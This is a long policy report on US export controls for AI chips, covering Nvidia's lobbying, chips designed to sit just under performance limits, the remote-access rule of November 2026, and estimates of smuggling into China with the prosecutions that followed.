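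*Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls* (Rocco) describes how, by July 2026, senators had added three bills to a large amendment to the next defence bill. These were the AI Overwatch Act; the Chip Security Act, which would require ways to detect smuggled chips; and the MATCH Act, which covers chipmaking equipment. A news report republished by the Office of Sen. Jim Banks (2026) described significant opposition to all three in the technology industry. It also reported that a ban on selling Blackwell-class chips to countries of concern would last 18 months instead of two years. The shorter ban helps Nvidia, but the reason for the change isn't public.

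The lobbying intensified in September. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reports that industry groups led by the Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI and Google, wrote to congressional leaders to oppose the bills. Anthropic was again the notable exception. The letter may not reflect every member's exact view, but the cloud firms had less to gain from the legislation this time. The AI Overwatch Act now included limits on Chinese companies' use of chips in foreign data centres, which could drive customers away from cloud firms. Nvidia and AMD also asked the White House to intervene with lawmakers, according to Mills, whose account comes from Politico. The same approach had worked against the GAIN AI Act.

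The MATCH Act would press allied governments to restrict sales of chipmaking machines to China, and would apply American controls to their companies if they refused. The Dutch government objected on behalf of ASML, an equipment maker that expects China to provide about 20% of its revenue in 2026. ASML also maintains the machines it has already sold there, and an earlier version of the bill would have banned it from servicing restricted ones. The version that negotiators settled on would instead require ASML to get American permission, and would give allied governments 150 days to bring their own controls into line. The softer terms meet part of the objection, though Faisal doesn't attribute them to the Dutch.

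### Huang's resignation and return

In November 2026 Nvidia lost much of its political protection. News organisations reported on its dealings with Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials suspect of helping China obtain restricted chips. They also suspect that a former Megaspeed executive with whom Huang had a relationship worked for Chinese intelligence. Beijing denies that she is a spy, and Huang says he never believed that she was one or that Megaspeed was diverting chips. Huang resigned on 12 November.

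The chair of Nvidia's board, Harvey Jones, told investors the following week that the board did not intend to bring Huang back. Nvidia's shares fell sharply, and many technology executives campaigned for his return. On 23 November the board reinstated him. Nvidia announced that the vote was unanimous and that "input from senior levels of the United States government" had made the board confident that his return posed no risk to national security. The shares were up about 34% by midday, according to Nolan (2026), in *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang*.

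Trump said he had convinced the board. According to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026), Huang later told senators that the president had called him twice during his absence and that Vice President JD Vance had offered to make officials available to reassure the directors. The board had strong commercial reasons to change its mind, so Trump may be taking too much credit. Even so, the administration that decides on Nvidia's export licences had helped restore the company's chief executive while investigations into its sales were still open. This gave the administration a political interest in Nvidia's success on top of the financial one.

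Congress moved in the opposite direction. On the day of the resignation, the Republican Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said a consensus was developing in favour of limits on chip exports to China (The Korea Times' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026)). The Senate's Republican leader supported an investigation into Huang's influence on chip policy (Mollenkamp's *Calls for Nvidia probes, new chip export limits intensify* (2026)). Lawmakers also criticised Lutnick because the administration had refused to blacklist dozens of Chinese companies.

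All three bills had entered the Senate's amendment four months before the scandal, so support for tighter controls already existed. The scandal made it harder for congressional leaders to remove the bills in private. Senator Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Banking Committee, was the last lawmaker whose agreement the sponsors needed. He gave it on 3 December, shortly before he opened a hearing with Huang as the witness.

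### The Senate hearing

At the hearing, Huang said he now believed that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. He maintained that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed would divert them. A Justice Department official told Mollman and Feldman that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia. That is less reassuring if investigators never asked Huang about smuggling, and when Warren asked him whether anyone in the federal government had, he answered "Not that I recall", according to CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces blistering questions on chip scandal*.

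Huang's written evidence, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), lists as one of his principles that America should get the most advanced chips first and have access to more of them than any other country. This is the basic idea of the GAIN AI Act. Banks reminded him how hard Nvidia had fought the act and asked, "and now you're saying you're for it?" Huang still wants the world's AI infrastructure to use American technology, and he told senators that American companies should be able to sell older chips abroad if the government allows it. Giving America priority and supplying the rest of the world are compatible if Nvidia has enough chips for everyone, but they conflict in a shortage.

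Nvidia also promised to change how it polices itself. It created the post of chief compliance officer and formed a board committee of independent directors to oversee export controls. Scott doubted that promises were enough, and in his opening statement he asked whether companies could be trusted with such technology "without perpetual oversight" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

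None of the three bills had become law by 5 December 2026. The House had passed its own version of the defence bill in July by 216 votes to 212 (News Radio 94.3 WSC's *House Passes $1.1 Trillion Defense Policy Bill* (2026)). House and Senate leaders had since agreed to include the chip measures in a joint text, which they expected to publish within days. Both chambers then had to pass it and Trump had to sign it. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) that Trump would have to sign the bill with almost anything in it because he wanted its military spending. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, gave at least a couple of the measures up to a 65% chance of passing. He spoke on the day Scott gave his support, so the chance may now be higher.

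### How much did lobbying change?

The table sets what Nvidia wanted beside the administration's own reasons for each decision.

| Decision | What Nvidia wanted | Result | The administration's own reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Rule, May 2025 | Withdrawal | Won | Investment deals in the Gulf and better relations with middle-tier countries |
| H20, April to August 2025 | Free sale to China | Lost, then won for a 15% share | First security, then magnets from China and revenue |
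| Weaker Blackwell chip, October 2025 | Permission to sell to China | Lost | Security |
| GAIN AI Act, December 2025 | Removal from the defence bill | Won | Freedom to decide which chips China could buy |
| H200, December 2025 to January 2026 | Permission to sell to China | Won, with conditions and a 25% duty | Revenue and Chinese dependence on American chips |
| Three bills, 2026 | Removal or weaker terms | Undecided | Freedom to negotiate, against pressure from Congress |

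The withdrawal of the Diffusion Rule is weak evidence of corporate influence. Trump's officials had inherited the rule and disliked it, foreign governments were complaining about it, and it hindered deals the president wanted. The administration would probably have withdrawn or rewritten it even if Nvidia had said nothing.

The H20 decision is better evidence of Nvidia's influence. The Trump administration reversed its own restriction on the chip after only three months, so something must have changed its mind. Huang's appeals and China's restrictions on magnets both came in those months, and either could have been enough. The H20 was useful in the trade talks partly because Nvidia was so willing to sell it.

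Nvidia's influence is easiest to see in the approval of H200 sales to China. Nvidia was the main party asking for the sales, though Trump also expected revenue from them. The Chinese government restricted purchases of the chip, which suggests that Trump didn't offer it mainly to get something from China, although he may have misjudged what Beijing wanted. The approval didn't bring Nvidia much business. Mills reports that Bernstein analysts forecast a fall in the company's share of China's AI chip market from about 40% in 2025 to 8% by the end of 2026.

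Comparing what companies ask for with what they get can also miss the most important kind of influence, which is persuading officials to want what the company wants. A company that has convinced the president's advisers has little need to lobby against them. Sacks and Lutnick both argued that chip sales would keep China dependent on American technology, a case Huang had made in public and in private. The two officials may have reached that view independently, since it also suits a government that wants to export more.

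Nvidia seems to have needed White House support for almost all of its wins, and its own effort may have decided the cases in which officials were divided. The GAIN AI Act was probably one of those cases. Trump's opposition might have been enough to defeat it, since Republican leaders in Congress rarely defied him in 2025, but Nvidia gave them a business argument for doing what he wanted.

If Congress passes the AI Overwatch Act, Nvidia will lose few sales at first, because the government already bars its Blackwell chips from China. The act will restrict the president more, because he would be unable to approve those chips as part of a trade deal for 18 months, and Congress would have time to block his licences for weaker ones. Nvidia has won most of its concessions by persuading the president, who could grant them quickly. Under the act, it would also have to worry about objections from several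 hundred members of Congress.

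## How do firms keep selling within the letter of the rules?

Suppliers can often keep selling without getting a rule changed. Nvidia has made chips that fall just below American limits, and Chinese companies have rented chips abroad that they weren't allowed to buy. Both practices were lawful. By the time the US government tightened the rules, Chinese developers had used the chips for about a year or longer.

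### The A800 and H800

Under a numerical limit, a chip designer knows exactly how powerful a chip it may sell. Buyers pay for performance, so if officials bar chips that score 100 or more, the most valuable legal chip scores 99. The designer can often make one quickly by disabling part of an existing chip.

In October 2022, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* restricted advanced AI chips and computers that contain them. A chip needed a licence for China only if its performance score was at least 4,800 and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100 scored 4,992 and had a connection speed of exactly 600. Within about a month, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with the same performance score but its connection slowed to 400. It then slowed the connection of the newer H100 from 900 to 400, again without lowering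 the performance score, and sold the result as the H800.

Connection speed matters because developers train a large model on many chips that constantly exchange results, and a slow connection leaves some chips idle. But engineers can avoid much of the delay by having the chips send data while they calculate. DeepSeek did this on the 2,048 H800s it used to train V3, the model from which it developed R1. The 2022 limit on connection speed made training less convenient but left Chinese buyers with all of the H100's computing power.

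### The H20

BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the connection test and relied on the performance score and performance density, which is the score divided by the chip's area. A chip needed a licence if it scored at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 with a density of at least 5.92. BIS also created a lower tier for chips that scored at least 2,400 with a density of at least 1.6, or at least 1,600 with a density of at least 3.2. Exporters could sell these to China after notifying BIS, unless it objected.

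The H800 was far above the new limits, and the A800 was slightly above them. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, fell just below even the lower tier.

| Chip or limit | Performance score | Connection speed (GB/s) | Performance density | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 limit (a chip had to reach both) | 4,800 | 600 | No limit | No limit |
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | About 2,000 |
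| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | About 2,000 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | 19.4 | 3,350 |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | 19.4 | 3,350 |
| 2023 lower tier (either pair) | 2,400, or 1,600 | No limit | 1.6, or 3.2 | No limit |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | 4,000 |

Nvidia kept the H20's density low by using a very large chip. The H20 has about the same area as the H100 but performs 15% as many operations per second. If the H20 had been half the size with the same score, its density would have been about 5.8, and BIS would have controlled the chip. Two smaller data-centre chips that Nvidia designed for China also fell just below the limits. The L20 had a density of 3.1, against a limit of 3.2, and the L2 scored 1,544, against a limit of 1,600.

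The H20 stayed useful for running models because that work often depends more on memory than on arithmetic. To write each token of an answer, a chip has to read the model's weights from memory. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 70 gigabytes. The H20 can read 4,000 gigabytes per second, so it can produce at most 57 tokens per second for a single user, compared with 48 for the H100. The H20 also has 96 gigabytes of memory to the H100's 80, which leaves more room for long conversations.

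The H20 loses this advantage when it serves many users at once. Each time a chip reads the weights, it can then use them for every user, so arithmetic speed becomes the limit. In this example, the H20 produces more text than an H100 with up to about 44 simultaneous users, but with several hundred users an H100 could produce nearly seven times as much as an H20.

Training also depends heavily on arithmetic, and a developer would need nearly seven H20s to match one H100. The 2023 limits therefore reduced what a Chinese laboratory could train with each chip. But developers increasingly improve models by having them write many answers and learn from the best ones, and the H20 is better suited to that part of training.

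The government began to restrict the H20's memory bandwidth only in April 2025. The January 2026 Federal Register rule that opened the way for H200 sales limits both the performance score and memory bandwidth. The performance limit is 21,000, and AMD's MI325X scores about 20,900. AMD had been selling that chip since 2024, so in this case officials seem to have set the limit just above an existing product.

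### Renting the chips instead

A Chinese company that rents chips abroad can use the same hardware as an American laboratory instead of a weakened version. The supplier can sell that hardware at full price to the data centre's owner.

This was lawful because BIS treated renting out computing power as a service, not an export. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* traces this position to an opinion that BIS issued in January 2009 and reaffirmed in 2014, before anyone was renting chips to train large language models.

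BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that since November 2023 exporters had needed a licence to send advanced chips to a Chinese-owned company anywhere in the world. An exporter therefore needed a licence to sell H100s to a Chinese firm's Malaysian subsidiary, but a Malaysian company could buy them without one and rent them to the subsidiary.

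Some of the reported deals were large. In November 2025, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, had arranged to use about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia. A month later, the *Financial Times* reported that the Chinese technology company Tencent was renting much of a site in Japan with about 15,000 Blackwell chips, under contracts worth more than $1.2 billion. In March 2026, the *Journal* described a plan for ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, to use about 36,000 Blackwell chips in Malaysia, which would provide more computing power than 80,000 H100s.

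Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies own just over 5% of the world's compute. This figure leaves out the compute they rent, so it understates how much they can use.

### The remote access rule of November 2026

BIS restricted this kind of renting in an interim final rule that took effect when the Federal Register published it on 19 November 2026. The rule has separate licence requirements for renting and for chip exports to countries like Malaysia and Thailand, and the renting requirement applies to data centres in any foreign country. The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) emphasised the exports, while *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) began with renting.

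Under the interim final rule described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers controlled chips needs a licence if they know the chips are for a data centre providing "significant" compute to companies from China, Macau or other places under a US arms embargo. A company counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, even if the company itself is elsewhere. The rule also applies when a data centre starts serving such customers with chips it originally bought for another purpose.

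Compute counts as "significant" above 12 million points of aggregate total processing performance, which is the sum of all the chips' performance scores. About 760 H100s or about 330 Blackwell chips would reach that threshold. DeepSeek's cluster of H800s would have totaled almost three times the threshold, INF Tech's reported deal about seven times and ByteDance's more than 100 times.

The other requirement covers chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them. According to Stan, the rule describes these countries as having "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt from this requirement if monthly reports are filed. This gives large American cloud firms an advantage. Microsoft, for example, could equip a data centre in Malaysia more easily than a local competitor could.

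Data centres that were already providing significant compute to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. If they continue without one, they "face future export restrictions". Such restrictions would matter to most cloud firms, which will want the next generation of American chips, but would matter little to an owner that never needed more. The public can comment on the rule until 19 January.

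BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from using remote computing in third countries to get around existing restrictions. It also announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule, although BIS normally writes export controls itself.

Firms could respond to the new threshold as they did to the old ones. BIS adds together the capacity of "linked" data centres, those networked to share resources and work as one. Suppose a Chinese company rents 700 H100s at each of ten sites that have no such links. Each site stays below 12 million points, although the company rents 7,000 chips in total. It would struggle to train one large model across the sites, but it could run a separate copy of a finished model at each. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to check whether BIS might count them together, and to consider separating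 the compute that serves Chinese customers.

Officials will also depend on data-centre operators to report how customers use the chips. EconoTimes' *U.S. Extends Advanced Computing Controls to Data Centers Worldwide* (2026) explains that the rule exempts qualifying commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose products or videos. ByteDance needs enormous amounts of compute for such systems, but the same chips can train a language model. Operators must also check who owns and controls their customers, even though they may lose a large contract if they check strictly.

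The rule appears not to cover data centres inside the United States, because a company that installs chips there is not exporting them. So a Chinese firm might still be able to rent American chips in Texas that it could no longer rent in Malaysia, unless another law prevented it.

### Chipmaking machines below the controlled level

Equipment makers also sell up to the limit of the rules. American controls on chipmaking machines depend partly on what the buyer's factory produces. A Chinese plant that makes advanced processors faces tight restrictions, while one that makes older chips for cars or appliances can still buy many machines. A US House committee found that Chinese companies bought $38 billion of equipment from the five largest makers in 2024, largely without breaking any law. That was 66% more than in 2022 and about 39% of the five firms' sales.

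Some of these machines can also help make advanced chips. An older lithography machine can print finer patterns if the factory exposes each layer several times, although this costs more and produces more faulty chips. SMIC had no EUV machines, so it probably used this method to make the advanced processor in a phone Huawei released in 2023.

Governments have also set limits close to the specifications of existing equipment. The Dutch controls of 2023 covered lithography machines that could align one layer with another to within 1.5 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre). ASML's NXT:1980Di, at 1.6 nanometres, fell just outside them. ASML had launched it years earlier, so the company had not designed it to avoid the rule. The United States soon restricted sales of such machines to advanced Chinese plants.

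Suppliers can earn money from a machine long after selling it, because factories need spare parts and engineers to keep it working precisely. Since 2022, US citizens and companies have needed a licence to support advanced Chinese plants, but suppliers can generally still service machines at plants that make older chips. In December 2024, BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* extended American control over foreign-made equipment and added 140 names to the Entity List.

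### Buying before the deadline

When officials announce a rule in advance, customers have time to stock up. Chinese buyers had good reason to hurry as new Dutch controls approached in 2023, and China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 8% in the first quarter to 46% in the third. ASML attributed most of the increase to earlier orders for less advanced machines, which it could fill because other customers had delayed theirs.

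Chinese customers also bought chips early. In August 2023 the *Financial Times* reported that leading Chinese internet companies had ordered $5 billion of Nvidia chips, partly because they feared new American restrictions. The orders included about 100,000 A800s for delivery that year. BIS barred sales of the A800 to China that October.

BIS can avoid some of this rush by issuing an interim final rule. The remote access rule, for example, bound exporters immediately, before the public had commented (Bureaucracy Times, *Federal Register Watch*, 2026). But this means companies can point out a badly drawn threshold only after it has become law.

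### Does selling up to the limit defeat its purpose?

Some officials regard chips like the H800 and H20 as a way around the controls. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, warned in December 2023 that if a company redesigned a chip to get around a particular limit so that China could use it for AI, she would control it the next day. BIS had already described its October 2023 rules as closing loopholes, according to *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips*.

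Nvidia rejects the charge that it follows the letter of the rules but not the spirit. When it introduced the A800, it pointed out that the chip passed the government's clear test and could not be programmed to exceed the limit. After a House committee criticised its sales to China in April 2025, Nvidia replied that the government tells American companies what they can sell and where, and that Nvidia follows those directions to the letter. This is a fair defence against an accusation of cheating. A numerical limit is useful because it lets a company know, before designing a product, whether the product can be sold.

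A vaguer rule would cause different problems. If BIS barred any chip that was "useful for advanced AI", a designer could spend years on a product without knowing whether officials would allow it. Companies with political connections would probably get better answers. Some firms would avoid harmless sales, while others would sell as much as they could and argue about the wording later.

A lawful sale can still defeat the purpose of a control. The H800 is the clearest example, because it gave Chinese laboratories all the H100's computing power for training. The H20 was much worse for training, so the 2023 rule achieved part of its aim, but BIS had set no limit on the memory bandwidth that made the chip good at running models. In both cases, the main fault was in what BIS chose to measure. Nvidia knew its chips better than any official did, so it was well placed to see the weakness, but it had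 no commercial reason to help BIS fix it.

BIS could make such redesigns less attractive by controlling total computing power as well as the power of each chip, so that buyers couldn't make up for weaker chips by ordering more. The remote access rule is based on total computing power, so renting out slower chips doesn't help a cloud firm avoid it. A similar cap on direct sales would require BIS to track what each buyer already owned.

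The risk of a sudden rule change also gives suppliers some reason for caution. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge when the government restricted the H20. But the government took more than a year to do so, despite Raimondo's promise to act the next day. In the financial year to January 2025, which covered most of the H20's time on the market, Nvidia's sales to China and Hong Kong were about $17 billion. The H20 accounted for only part of that, but Nvidia probably still made money by designing it to fit the limit.

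## What does the enforcement record show?

Smugglers have probably taken several hundred thousand advanced AI chips into China, and the large companies that made and sold them have faced little penalty. US authorities have fined big suppliers for other illegal sales, usually years later, but for chip smuggling they have mostly prosecuted traders and individual employees. Knowingly breaking the rules during a shortage would be a bad bet for a supplier, but selling to a middleman without finding out where the chips go is much less risky.

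### How many chips have reached China?

Nobody can count smuggled chips, so researchers extrapolate from the cases that come to light. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, made some of the first estimates. CNAS (2023) guessed that hundreds, or perhaps a few thousand, controlled AI chips would reach China that year. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) gives a median estimate of 140,000 chips for 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

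The 2024 estimate comes from a model of two smuggling routes. In one, shell companies buy small numbers of chips from resellers outside China and send them on. In the other, smugglers set up a cloud company, order large numbers of chips directly from server makers or chip designers, and pass some of them on. The researchers ran the model many times with different plausible numbers of front companies and order sizes. They also found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The sellers' claimed stock implied a total of about 100,000 H100s, though sellers may exaggerate.

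Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) extends the count to the end of 2025. Its median estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents, about 3% of the world's AI compute and a third of China's. Epoch AI also converted the CNAS estimate and a later one by Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, to H100-equivalents. The table gives each median with its 90% range.

| Period | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
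|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | Based on CNAS | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| 2025 | No estimate | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) |
| Both years | No estimate | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

Epoch AI estimated smuggling to China from both ends of the trade. At one end, it added up reported cases of chips leaving the legal supply chain, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and then adjusted for false allegations, chips that never reached China, and undiscovered smuggling. The result depends heavily on how much smuggling has gone undiscovered, as a simplified calculation shows. If half of the 282,000 reached China, and reporters and investigators have found a quarter of all smuggling, the true total would be 564,000, close to the 530,000 from Epoch AI's fuller calculation. It would be 176,000 if they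 had found 80%, and 1.4 million if they had found only 10%. Epoch AI considers detection rates from 10% to 80% plausible.

At the other end, Epoch AI estimated how many sellers operate in China and how much each sells. That gave a median of about 700,000, with an even wider range.

The three estimates agree fairly well, but they aren't independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS method. Two cases account for almost 90% of the computing power in Epoch AI's list of diversions, and the allegations in both are still largely unproven. One case involves servers made by Supermicro, and the other involves the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed.

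Customs records provide separate evidence of possible smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy roughly 180,000 H100-equivalents. This evidence is only suggestive, because two countries' trade records often disagree for innocent reasons, but it covers just one possible smuggling route. The best guess seems to be a total of several hundred thousand smuggled H100-equivalents, and even the low end of Epoch AI's range would be enough for several very large data centres.

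### The cases

The table covers the main penalties and prosecutions involving chips, chipmaking equipment and related technology sold to China. None of the outcomes listed is a trial verdict.

| Firm or people | Conduct | Value | Outcome | Years from last sale to penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seagate | Hard drives to Huawei, 2020–21 | $1.1 billion | $300 million fine, 2023 | 1.6 | Settled |
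| GlobalFoundries | Wafers to an affiliate of SMIC, 2021–22 | $17.1 million | $500,000 fine, 2024 | 2.1 | Disclosed by the company |
| Cadence | Chip-design tools to a Chinese military university, 2015–21 | About $45 million | About $140 million in criminal and civil penalties, 2025 | 4.3 | Admitted (guilty plea) |
| Applied Materials | Chipmaking machines to China, 2020–22 | $126 million | $252 million fine, 2026 | 3.6 | Admitted |
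| TSMC | Chips that reached Huawei, up to 2024 | Not published | Investigation | – | Alleged |
| Hao Global and its owner (Texas) | H100s and H200s, 2024–25 | At least $160 million, including attempts | Guilty pleas, 2025 | – | Admitted |
| ALX Solutions' operators (California) | H100s and other chips, 2022–25 | Tens of millions of dollars | Two people charged, 2025 | – | Alleged |
| Janford Realtor's operators (Florida) | 400 A100s, 2024–25 | About $4 million | Four people charged, 2025 | – | Alleged when charged |
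| Three people linked to Supermicro | AI servers, 2024–25 | $2.5 billion bought, at least $510 million diverted | Charged in 2026; one guilty plea | – | Partly admitted |
| Three men in Singapore | AI servers | $390 million | Charged with fraud, 2025 | – | Alleged |
| Nine people in Taiwan | AI servers | Not given | Charged, 2026 | – | Alleged |
| Megaspeed | About 50,000 chips unaccounted for | About $1.7 billion | Criminal investigation | – | Suspected |

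None of the four corporate fines was for an AI chip. Seagate kept selling hard drives to Huawei after a 2020 rule had cut Huawei off from goods made with American technology. Seagate's two main competitors stopped, so Seagate became Huawei's only supplier of hard drives. The fine was $300 million, or 27% of the value of the sales, payable in instalments over five years. BIS estimated that this was still more than twice Seagate's profit on the sales, because hard drives have much lower margins than AI chips.

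Applied Materials, an American maker of chipmaking equipment, sent machines to its Korean subsidiary for assembly and then on to a Chinese customer that BIS had put on the Entity List. BIS (2026) fined it twice the value of the machines, the most the law allows. Applied Materials (2026) attributed the shipments to its misunderstanding of the rules. The company admits the conduct in the settlement agreement, as quoted by Supply Chain Dive. The fine was probably several times the company's profit on these sales, but less than 1% of its annual revenue.

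The chip manufacturer GlobalFoundries paid a penalty equal to only 3% of the value of its illegal shipments after reporting them itself. Such leniency gives companies a good reason to report violations they discover, but less reason to prevent them.

TSMC's case matters most for AI. In 2024 analysts took apart a Huawei AI processor and found silicon made by TSMC, which US rules had barred from making such chips for Huawei. TSMC had apparently made the silicon for Sophgo, another Chinese chip designer. TSMC alerted the US government. Lennart Heim, then a researcher at RAND, estimated that TSMC had made nearly three million chips matching Sophgo's design. That is more chips than in any of the smuggling estimates, though each was much weaker than a current Nvidia product.

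Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC could face a fine of $1 billion or more, as CNAS notes. In February 2026, BIS described its $252 million penalty for Applied Materials as its second-highest ever, behind Seagate's, so it can't have fined TSMC close to $1 billion by then. TSMC had a better chance than most suppliers of noticing something wrong, because it had the chip's design and its Chinese customer wasn't a remote shell company.

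### The Supermicro servers

The largest smuggling prosecution so far targets people inside the supply chain. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged Wally Liaw, a co-founder and board member of Supermicro, along with the general manager of its Taiwan office and an outside broker, Ting-Wei Sun. The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes the alleged scheme.

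A company in Southeast Asia ordered $2.5 billion of Supermicro servers over two years and claimed they were for its own use. A shipping firm repacked many of them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. Servers worth $510 million went there in a few weeks of spring 2025, just after the United States restricted the H20.

Supermicro's compliance staff inspected the buyer's warehouse in August 2025. Prosecutors allege that the conspirators had filled it with thousands of non-working copies of the servers that had already gone to China. Before a separate inspection by the Commerce Department, security cameras filmed Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to move labels and serial numbers onto dummy servers.

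Sun pleaded guilty, according to an October report, *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026). Liaw denies the charges, and the Taiwan manager was still a fugitive when prosecutors announced them. Fortune (2026) notes that prosecutors haven't accused Supermicro itself, although the company had broken export rules before.

If the allegations are true, a senior executive deceived the company's compliance team to increase sales. A company can ship to smugglers even when its compliance staff are honest, because the people who win orders have a reason to mislead the compliance staff. A barred buyer who pays 20% extra can nearly triple a server maker's profit on the sale. Even at the normal price, a $2.5 billion order would be a great success for whoever brought it in.

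Other governments are bringing cases too. ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026) reports that one of the nine defendants worked for Nvidia and two for Supermicro. In February 2025, prosecutors in Singapore accused three men of lying to server suppliers about where the machines would end up. The methods are often similar. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes legitimate-looking companies, falsely labeled goods, and transit points in Southeast Asia.

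These prosecutions were much faster than the corporate fines. Hao Global's owner pleaded guilty within about five months of his last shipment, and the Supermicro charges came less than a year after the spring deliveries. But prosecuting a few individuals doesn't recover the chips, and it costs the companies that made them little.

### The Megaspeed inquiry

Megaspeed is a much larger buyer, and the authorities have yet to establish whether it smuggled anything. Between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips in hardware worth $4.6 billion, according to Bloomberg reporting cited by Epoch AI. Nvidia's inspectors found equipment containing about 86,000 of the chips at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 or so could be in China, in storage or at sites the inspectors didn't visit. Epoch AI's estimate allows for none of them having reached China.

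The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to the company, and in June Nvidia put Megaspeed on a "no sell" list. Federal agents visited Megaspeed's Singapore office that month, and the Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. The two departments did not confirm this publicly until 16 November 2026, in a statement covered by The Express Tribune's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026). They promised to use the full force of the law against "any criminal conduct that may have occurred", which suggests they had not yet decided whether to bring charges.

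The inquiry has also divided the US government. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused the Commerce Department of ignoring reports that Megaspeed was moving Nvidia technology to China.

Huang told the Senate hearing in December that Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed because the company seemed reluctant to let inspectors see some of the boxes at its data centres (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). But Megaspeed imported another $787 million of Nvidia chips after that decision, according to Bloomberg's findings (reported in Stanciuc, 2026, *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*). Megaspeed had bought from a server maker as well as from Nvidia directly, so Nvidia's own refusal to sell wasn't enough to cut it off.

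More evidence may come from outside the United States. A server containing 72 restricted Blackwell chips has reportedly turned up in a Shanghai data centre linked to a former Megaspeed executive. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports that both countries are investigating, that prosecutors have charged a Chinese citizen over 917 smuggled servers, and that Megaspeed has announced an audit of its stock. An honest audit could establish fairly quickly whether Megaspeed can account for the missing 50,000 chips, which is the most important question. If it can show them to inspectors, much of the case against it would no longer hold, and Epoch AI's list of known diversions would lose more than a third of its computing power.

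### Why liability usually stops at the reseller

Suppose Nvidia sells chips to a server maker in Taiwan, which sells servers to a cloud company in Malaysia, which secretly sends them to China. The Malaysian company has broken American law by re-exporting the chips without a licence. Nvidia and the server maker, whose sales were legal on their face, are generally liable only if they knew the chips were going to China or helped get them there.

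BIS can fine a company that itself ships to a forbidden buyer even if the company didn't know it was breaking the law, as happened to Applied Materials, but a criminal conviction requires a wilful violation. Most cases against suppliers further up the chain depend on evidence of what they knew.

Under the export regulations, knowing something includes being aware that it is highly probable, and officials can infer that awareness when a company consciously disregards or wilfully avoids the facts. BIS guidance tells exporters not to "self-blind" by cutting off information that would normally reach them. Prosecutors still have to show what a supplier's employees suspected at the time, which is difficult in a long supply chain because each firm deals with the next one and may have plausible paperwork for the stated destination.

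Nvidia says it has no physical control over its chips once it has sold them. When a senator asked about firms that rent out computing power, Huang said of the final users that "obviously they're not my customers", according to Mollman and Feldman. He called identifying them a real problem. This is mostly fair, but Nvidia sometimes checks on equipment after selling it. One Chinese broker told The Information that his $120 million order was large enough to require a visit from Nvidia employees to check that the equipment had been installed properly. Dent (2026) reports in *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* that US officials have identified gaps in Nvidia's checks on buyers.

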